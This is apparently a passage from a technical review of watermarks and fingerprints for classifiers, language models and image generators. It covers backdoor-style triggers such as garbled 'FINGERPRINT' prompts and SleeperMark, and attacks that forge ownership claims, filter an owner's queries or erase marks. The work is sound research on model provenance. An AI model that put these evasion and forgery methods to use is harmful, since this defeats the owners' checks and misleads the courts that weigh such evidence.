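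| Task | Highest rate in innocent models | Lowest rate in stolen copies | Independent model, accuser's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% to 100.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 12.0% | 63.0% | 87.6% to 97.0% |
| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | 3.7% | 2.0% | 68.0% |

Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two middle columns the most sensible threshold. The false claims would have succeeded even with the stolen-copy rate as the threshold, which is usually the strictest choice. The exception is the face task, where the honest mark barely survived in the copies, so that rate is too low to block false claims. Still, a commercial service that the researchers could access only through queries matched 68% of their samples.

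The attack also took little compute. On CIFAR-10, the accuser needed about three hours on one graphics processor to train ten extra models, and another 14 minutes to make the samples. An accuser whose own model was only 80% accurate could pass the strictest threshold against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. However, the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

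The ownership test uses only labels, so entanglement doesn't protect the suspect. Requiring all samples to share one target label helped a little on CIFAR-10. In the hardest case, the attack scored 69.3% with this requirement and 94.3% when the accuser could use any wrong label, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues. On ImageNet, the single-label attack did better, scoring 87.6% compared with 72.6% for the any-label attack. A judge could ask to see overlap inside the accuser's model, but that might not help either, because adversarial examples may well produce the internal features of the target class.

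### What a judge can check

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's samples on them. If these models also appear stolen, the judge rejects the claim. The same check would correct an honest owner's mistaken baseline, since it measures the clean-model rate directly. An accuser could copy the judge's models through queries and design samples that don't make them appear stolen, so Liu and colleagues recommend that judges limit how many disputes people can bring or make disputes expensive to bring.

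The judge could instead choose the watermark samples. But in the entangled scheme the samples depend on the model, so the owner would have to send the model to the judge first. Owners would have to do this for every model they deploy, although few models will ever end up in a dispute.

Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 test of the any-label attack, this reduced the share of matching samples from 94.3% to 32.5%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual. The accuser could respond by changing the images more, although a judge might then notice the changes.

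These remedies assume that owners timestamp their commitments, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Without a timestamp, the accuser can wait for a rival's model to appear, query it, and tailor the samples so that they make that model look stolen but not the judge's independent models. Lukas and colleagues mention that Microsoft, Google and IBM have studied model watermarks, but this doesn't show that anyone has relied on an entangled mark in a dispute. The Amazon test was an experiment on a real service, and it shows how such evidence could mislead a court.

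### Recognising the owner's queries

A thief can also leave the mark in the model and try to recognise the owner's queries, giving random answers to any input that looks suspicious. This requires no retraining, but the service also gives wrong answers to ordinary users whose inputs look unusual.

Jia and colleagues tested two standard anomaly detectors on Fashion-MNIST. The local outlier factor, which flags points in unusually sparse surroundings, caught 99.93% of the watermark samples and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, caught 92.82% and lowered accuracy by 8.64 points.

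Either detector would badly weaken the owner's case. With the first, the owner would see the target label about 10% of the time, however well the copy had learned the mark. With the second, a copy that would otherwise match 60% of the samples would appear to match about 14%. The owner would then need nearly 700 queries for a 90% chance of proving theft at the 5% significance level, and that many queries could attract attention.

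The detectors examined activity in the last hidden layer, where Jia and colleagues had found the least separation between watermark samples and the target class. If the two groups had coincided there, no detector could have caught nearly all the watermark samples while letting most of the target-class samples through. Despite entanglement, the samples evidently remained distinguishable to the detectors, as they did to the attacks that remove the mark.

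Jia and colleagues conclude that the thief has to sacrifice performance, which is true for these detectors. But filtering reduced accuracy far more than the best removal attacks, which lowered it by less than a point on CIFAR-10. A thief with the weights and a little data would do better to remove the mark. A thief who preferred filtering could probably reduce this loss by passing suspicious inputs to a weaker, unmarked model, which would still answer many of them correctly.

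Samples built from task images can still be detectable. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to spot their own samples. It caught almost every side-by-side picture and mistook only 20 of 45,000 ordinary images for one, so a thief could block this version of the mark while rejecting almost no ordinary images. Blended pictures were much safer because the classifier mistook nearly half of ordinary images for them.

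### Why false labels cause trouble

Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, propose samples that are closer to the task in another way, because the owner labels them correctly. They are mainly concerned with "evasion", by which they mean fooling a model with adversarial inputs, but they also test whether a thief can filter out the owner's queries.

Some researchers argue that teaching a network false labels leaves shortcuts that strangers can exploit. To test this, they searched for a single pattern of at most 200 changed pixels that would make a network misclassify as many ImageNette pictures as possible. The pattern fooled an unmarked network on 2.44% of pictures, a network marked with MEA-Defender on 67.08%, and one with the entangled mark on 83.20%. An owner who uses the entangled mark may therefore be selling a model that is much easier to fool than an unmarked one.

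The attack may also help a thief find the mark. It didn't aim at any particular class, but the pictures that fooled the model tended to receive the mark's target label. A thief who has to guess the source and target classes in a ten-class task has 90 possible pairs to try, and learning the target would reduce them to nine.

Zhu and colleagues also question why some marks survive extraction. They made a crude mark by relabelling unaltered images of one class as another and training the network on them very often. It transferred to copies better than more sophisticated marks. In the extreme case, the network mislabelled the whole source class, but its overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. Ordinary queries from that class then passed the mark to the copy.

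Something similar happened with two published designs on CIFAR-10. The margin-based network misclassified 11.5% of its own training images, and the MEA-Defender network 4.7%. Zhu and colleagues removed these images from the thief's queries and extracted the models again. In the copies, the margin-based mark's success rate fell from 78.6% to 53.4%, and MEA-Defender's fell from 87.8% to 30.4%. Much of the apparent benefit of tying the mark to the task therefore came from mistakes on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues didn't report this test for the entangled mark, though Lukas and colleagues had seen networks with that mark fail on entire classes.

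### Hard images with correct labels

The owner makes the new samples with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The owner steers this process to produce pictures that clearly show, say, a dog, but that ordinary classifiers mislabel. The owner then trains the protected network to label such pictures correctly. A copy of that network should also label them correctly, while an independent model should not.

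A rival might simply have a better model, so the owner also keeps a control set of similar pictures that the protected network gets wrong. The ownership score is

accuracy on watermark samples − accuracy on control samples

The score is a model's accuracy on the watermark samples minus its accuracy on the control samples. A strong independent model that gets 40% of both sets right scores zero, while a copy that gets 90% of the watermark samples and 10% of the control samples right scores 80 points. Unmarked networks scored between −1 and 0.2 points on the three datasets tested, so the control set guards well against accidental false claims. A dishonest accuser could still look for pictures that most models get right to use as watermark samples, and pictures that most get wrong to use as controls.

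In the filtering test, the thief represented each query using the early layers of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, then flagged unusual queries with an isolation forest for each class. The table shows how much of each mark the owner could still detect, with the loss of accuracy in brackets. The last row uses the score with control samples.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
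|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 78.8% (5.0 points) | 17.4% (7.4 points) | 61.4% (5.2 points) |
| MEA-Defender | 34.2% (4.8 points) | 37.8% (6.5 points) | 1.2% (3.2 points) |
| Margin-based | 75.2% (4.9 points) | 62.8% (6.6 points) | 36.0% (4.0 points) |
| Hard images, correct labels | 91.8% (5.2 points) | 94.0% (8.0 points) | 93.4% (4.8 points) |

The correctly labelled pictures were the hardest to filter on every dataset. MEA-Defender did worst on ImageNette even though its samples contain only task images, presumably because the joined halves make an odd picture. This filter missed the entangled mark more often than the detectors of Jia and colleagues did, but those detectors examined the stolen network's last hidden layer, where the trained response to the mark is easier to see. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a test of their mark against that kind of detector.

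The new mark also survived extraction better than the entangled one. In CIFAR-10 copies, it scored 88.0 points, while the entangled mark had a success rate of 40.8%. It was more vulnerable when the thief fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, which cut its score to 55.7 points and the network's accuracy from 94.0% to 88.9%. An owner could still prove theft with that score.

With correct labels, removing the mark makes the network worse at something it does well, which is close to the original aim of entanglement. But the skill covers a narrow set of artificial pictures that ordinary users would rarely submit, so a thief might lose little by sacrificing it. The thief could also train the model on other difficult pictures with correct labels. This could raise accuracy on the control samples, which would lower the ownership score while improving the model.

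## Evidence from language and image-generation models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers. In language and image-generation models, the watermark samples are usually secret prompts, each paired with an output that an unmarked model is unlikely to produce. Papers on language models usually call these pairs *fingerprints*.

Few researchers have measured entanglement in language and image-generation models. But several have compared natural-looking prompts and replies with odd-looking ones, and one team has deliberately kept its watermark separate from everything else the model has learned.

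### Why generative models are a different case

A language model builds its reply from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that wasn't copied from the owner's will almost never give an arbitrary secret reply by chance, so a few matches can prove where a copy came from. The owner can also choose how unlikely the reply should be, which a ten-class classifier hardly allows.

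These models also have a lot of spare capacity. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained 24,576 secret pairs into the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. A model with that much room can store a mark without using capacity that its other skills need.

Finally, many people who fine-tune these models don't care about the mark. Owners often publish the weights and expect users to train the model further on their own material. Fine-tuning a classifier on ordinary data teaches it little, but a user who wants a language model to answer in a new way trains it on thousands of examples it doesn't yet fit, which changes the weights more. A useful mark has to survive this training, but its survival isn't evidence that removing it would harm the model, because a user whose training happens to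 erase the mark still gets the model they wanted.

### Garbled prompts

An early scheme for generative models, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), uses ten prompts that nobody would type by accident. Each contains a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the reply is always the Japanese word for hedgehog.

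The designers marked 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned most of them on five datasets of sample requests and answers. When they embedded the mark by updating all the weights, 32% to 44% of the prompts that test for it still worked on ten of the models, and 78% on the other. A version with an added component survived completely, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to check for the mark.

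They then improved the version an owner can check through queries. They put the jumble inside a polite request to decrypt a message, and trained the model only on the reply, not on the jumble as well. Both changes helped, and the mark survived at 100% in 11 of 12 tests and at 75% in the other. The more natural request was also easier to learn: training loss started at about 1 instead of more than 3.

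Putting the garbled text in a more natural setting helped, but the text itself was still unlike anything in the users' data. Nasery and colleagues think this separation is why garbled prompts persist, since fine-tuning on ordinary requests has little effect on how a model responds to nonsense.

The drawback is that other inputs can also trigger the mark. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *ImF*, tested a published model with this fingerprint and found that replacing the jumble with a couple of Japanese characters was sometimes enough to produce the secret reply. A long question about investigating human rights violations also produced it. A thief might therefore discover the mark by typing gibberish.

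### Natural prompts with likely and unlikely replies

A service can refuse garbled prompts, so Nasery and colleagues wanted prompts that look like normal use. They had a language model generate a sentence beginning with a common English word and used the first 16 tokens of that sentence as the prompt. For the reply, they chose text to which the model being marked already gave some probability but which it wouldn't normally produce.

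To choose the secret reply, they rank every possible next token by probability and set aside the most likely ones until their total reaches 80%. They then pick at random from the next three. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 20%, 15%, 6%, 4% and 2%, followed by many smaller ones. The first three add up to 85% and are set aside, so the secret reply is one of the tokens at 6%, 4% and 2%. In practice, the chosen replies had an average probability of 1.4%. One prompt says that documentation is often overlooked and breaks off at "until the", and the reply continues with "final stages".

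For comparison, they gave similar prompts completely random replies. They put 1,024 pairs of each kind into Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned it for two epochs on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Some models had restrained training, which repeatedly pulls the weights back towards the original model's and mixes in text the original model wrote. The benchmark score is the marked model's average on six standard tests.

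| Secret reply | Training of the mark | Benchmark score | Pairs that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unrestrained | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Restrained | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Unrestrained | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Restrained | 61.1 | 77% |

Watermarks that paired natural prompts with plausible replies survived far better than those that paired them with random replies, and did less harm to the model. Watermarks with garbled prompts fell between the two in survival.

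Other results by Nasery and colleagues support the explanation that a reply lasts longer when it was already more likely under the model before marking. When they used smaller models to choose the replies, those replies were less likely under the model before it was marked, and fewer pairs survived. Fine-tuning also tended to erase the pairs that the marked model had learned less firmly.

This is the best evidence from language models that tying a mark to existing behaviour makes it last. However, it concerns how close the *reply* is to what the model would say anyway. Nobody measured whether the secret prompts and ordinary prompts share internal features, and the fine-tuning wasn't an attempt to remove the mark. The table also shows that the more durable version of the plausible mark lowers the benchmark score by about three points, which is a drawback for the model's owner rather than for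 someone trying to remove the mark.

Plausible replies are also weaker evidence, because an innocent model might give them. If the owner picks each reply at random from *k* candidates and tests *M* pairs, the chance that an innocent model matches at least *m* of them is at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three candidates, this limit on the probability of a chance result is about 1 in 7,000 for ten matches out of ten, but 24% for six out of ten. For 60 matches out of 100, it is below one in a million. An owner who expects to lose some pairs should therefore embed many, which is one reason Nasery and colleagues wanted a method that scales.

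### Replies that carry a hidden message

Wu and colleagues make the whole exchange look natural. They use steganography to hide the owner's identity in the reply's choice of words. In a simplified version, the owner assigns the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 to four equally likely next words, then picks the word whose code matches the next two bits of the message. The text reads normally, but anyone who knows the code can recover the message.

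A language model then writes a detailed request that this text would answer. The owner keeps revising the request until the unmarked model's answer is clearly different from the text. In one pair, the request is for a summary of about ten words on environmental debates in scientific journals, and the secret reply is such a summary.

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of pair on 15 models with one to eight billion parameters, using ten pairs per model. The three kinds were their own scheme, the garbled prompts, and Chain & Hash, which matches an ordinary question with an unrelated short reply such as "OK". One attack fine-tuned the model on Alpaca at a high learning rate. The other added instructions to every query, telling the model to watch for suspicious prompts and reason its way to a sensible answer. The table averages the success rates over all 15 models.

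| Type of pair | No attack | Fine-tuning | Added instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled prompt | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary question, unrelated reply | 99% | 75% | 99% | 55% |
| Natural request, fitting reply | 100% | 92% | 100% | 90% |

The garbled prompts survived fine-tuning slightly better than the natural pairs, but the added instructions suppressed them completely. As in the experiment by Nasery and colleagues, ordinary questions with unrelated replies were the easiest to forget. The questions in those pairs resemble the users' data, but the replies contradict it. This partial overlap is much like the intermediate similarity that causes the most forgetting in some studies of continual learning.

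Wu and colleagues argue that their pairs resist the added instructions because the reply fits the request. The table doesn't support this well, since the unrelated replies survived the instructions almost as often. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that the instructions catch telltale words such as "FINGERPRINT" in the prompt.

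A fitting reply did seem to help when the mark was weaker. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The instructions then cut the success rate from 57% to 25% for unrelated replies and from 91% to 76% for fitting ones.

They also averaged each marked model's weights with those of its unmarked counterpart. This removed the natural pairs in two of the 15 models and each other kind of pair in four, but left nearly all the pairs intact in the rest. Nasery and colleagues saw a more gradual effect, with an equal mix of their marked model and a related unmarked one keeping 61% of the pairs. But a thief who already has a good unmarked version of the model has little reason to steal the marked one.

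### A dish that doesn't exist

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wanted to help owners of text find out whether someone had trained a model on it. They put their mark in documents instead of a finished model, but they tested a similar idea, that a model will retain a secret it learns the same way it learns ordinary facts.

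Cui and colleagues invented an Argentine dish called Heritage Pie, containing pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. They further trained OLMo-7B, a finished model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 of these documents mixed with 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

To test the model's memory, they compared its loss on the invented fact with its loss on 1,000 false versions, such as one that places the pie in France:

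*z* = (loss on the invented fact − average loss on the false versions) / standard deviation of the false versions

A score below −1.7 is significant at the 5% level. The model scored −5.4 before further training and −4.6 after one epoch on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. It correctly answered 76.5% of direct questions about the pie's origin and ingredients.

The fact clearly survived, but this result comes from one invented dish in one model, and training on TriviaQA exercises the same kind of question answering that the test relies on. This part of the experiment also had no garbled mark for comparison, so it doesn't show that natural facts last longer than garbled marks.

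Cui and colleagues make a clearer case that the mark is hard to remove without losing other data at an earlier stage, when a developer filters the training data. They measured how often short sequences of words occurred in the data and how well another language model predicted them. Random strings and repeated passages stood out, so a simple filter could remove them. The pie documents resembled ordinary text on both measures, so this filter would have to discard a large share of that text to catch them. A developer could probably do better by looking for an unfamiliar name that appears in hundreds of documents. More varied writing makes the documents harder to spot as duplicates, but it also weakened the mark when there were few documents.

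### Erasing fingerprints

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* compares ordinary fine-tuning with more deliberate methods on the three kinds of pair that Wu and colleagues tested. Further fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints. Two new attacks that change the model's outputs but not its weights suppressed 90% to 100% of them, as did an older method that retrains the model.

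That older method comes from *MEraser*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model first on deliberately mismatched data and then on clean data. They report that this removes fingerprints effectively while maintaining the model's performance. The 2026 comparison adds that the method needs different settings for each kind of fingerprint. A thief who doesn't know the scheme may struggle to find settings that remove the mark without harming the model.

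*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes an attack on 16 of the fingerprints designed by Nasery and colleagues, which are plausible but uncommon replies. Blocking the model's most likely choices for the first token was enough to hide the fingerprint from an owner who checks only the start of the reply. The model often gave the secret reply a little later, though, so an owner who searched the whole answer could still find it. A version of the attack that covered more of the answer suppressed every fingerprint and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%.

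The same work suggests why blocking the secret reply does so little harm to the model. The model's normal answers to the secret prompt still rank just below the secret reply, so blocking that reply brings them back. A reply that was initially unlikely may also be more weakly memorised. The plausible replies had survived ordinary fine-tuning better than the alternatives, but none of the model's useful abilities depended on them.

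Suppressing a reply hides the mark from an owner who can only send queries. The mark remains in the weights, so an owner who obtained them could still find it.

### A trigger that works with any prompt

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aims for the opposite of entanglement. It keeps a text-to-image model's mark separate from what the model has learned about people, objects and styles, with the goal of letting users change that knowledge without disturbing the mark.

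The trigger is a short, secret string of odd characters that the owner can put in front of any prompt. The marked model then draws the requested picture as usual but adds a faint pattern encoding a 48-bit message, which the owner looks for in the picture. Without the trigger, the marked model should draw the same picture as the original model.

The researchers first train one network to turn the message into a pattern, *δ*, and another to read it back. They then train the image model itself. Let *P*(*x*) be the marked model's estimate of the finished picture for prompt *x*, *P*₀(*x*) the original model's estimate, and *x*⁺ the same prompt with the trigger. The loss is

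*η w*₁ ‖*P*(*x*⁺) − *P*₀(*x*⁺) − *δ*‖² + *w*₂ ‖*P*(*x*⁺) − *P*₀(*x*⁺)‖² + ‖*P*(*x*) − *P*₀(*x*)‖²

The model starts from noise and refines it in many steps. The weight *w*₁ is close to 1 in the last steps and close to 0 in the early ones, and *w*₂ is the reverse, so the first term adds the pattern near the end and the second keeps the early steps unchanged. The third term keeps ordinary prompts unaffected, and *η* sets the strength of the mark. Because training covers 10,000 different prompts, the only thing the model can consistently learn about the trigger is that it adds the pattern, whatever the picture shows.

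Wang and colleagues marked Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then adapted it as ordinary users do. They compared their mark with two older ones, WatermarkDM, which trains the model to draw one particular picture in response to a secret prompt, and AquaLoRA, which puts a message in every picture the model makes. The table shows the share of test pictures in which the owner could detect the mark with a false alarm rate below one in a million. For a 48-bit message, this requires at least 41 correct bits.

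| Further training | SleeperMark | WatermarkDM | AquaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a cartoon style (LoRA, 2,000 steps) | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learning a particular subject (DreamBooth, 1,000 steps) | 93.4% | 21.0% | 0.3% |
| Learning to follow outlines (ControlNet, 20,000 steps) | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AquaLoRA's result is the most relevant to entanglement because its mark is in every image the model generates. The users' pictures don't contain the mark, so every training step on them trains the model to leave it out. In the cartoon test, the mark was practically gone after 200 steps. SleeperMark avoids this because users' prompts don't contain the trigger.

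A secret trigger isn't enough to preserve a mark, since WatermarkDM has one and its mark still fades. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the model memorises the secret picture much as it would any other subject, so new subjects interfere with it. Neither rival method used a training term to entangle its mark, so the experiment shows that separation works, but not that an entangled mark would fail.

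SleeperMark's designers deliberately kept its mark apart from the model's task, yet crude training damaged both. DreamBooth normally includes a safeguard that helps the model remember the general category of the new subject. Without it, SleeperMark's message faded much faster, but after 600 steps the model could only repeat its few training pictures. Losing the mark and the model's abilities together under such training is therefore poor evidence that the two are entangled.

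### When separation protects a mark

Separation should help most when later training is unrelated to the mark. Nasery and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned marked models. More of the fingerprints survived training on mathematics problems than on Alpaca's general instructions, even when the two datasets were about the same size. They think the mathematics problems interfere less because they are less like the secret prompts.

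Natural-looking triggers help more against someone who inspects the prompts. A service could disable SleeperMark's default trigger by stripping odd strings from its users' requests, much as the added instructions disabled the garbled prompts. It can't reject the natural requests used by Wu and colleagues so easily without also rejecting some ordinary ones.

A mark confined to one part of a model is also easy to remove by replacing that part. Stable Signature, another older scheme, puts its message in the decoder, the component of Stable Diffusion that turns the model's compressed result into a full picture. Wang and colleagues found that this mark was highly vulnerable when they retrained the decoder or swapped it for a freely available one. SleeperMark's mark was almost unaffected because it lies in the main network. In DeepFloyd, a different kind of image model, they put SleeperMark in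 a component that enlarges the picture. Fine-tuning the component that creates the basic picture had almost no effect on the mark, but a thief with a suitable replacement for the enlarging component could presumably remove it outright.

The direct evidence that SleeperMark is separate inside the network is less convincing. The supplement to the published version, *SleeperMark* (2025), divides each weight's change during fine-tuning by its change during marking, then averages these ratios in each layer. A negative average means that fine-tuning worked against the mark. The most negative averages were in layers that had played little part in the marking, which the researchers take as the reason the mark survives. But marking had changed those layers least, so dividing by those very small changes would tend to give large values anyway.

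Separation between the mark and the task may not be the main factor. *RoMa*, another scheme for diffusion models, attributes the fragility of existing marks to "sharp minima", settings of the weights where a small movement in some directions greatly increases the error. A mark there can disappear after slight fine-tuning. This could happen whether or not the mark shares features with the task, so an owner might make either kind of mark last longer by training it to tolerate small changes in the weights.
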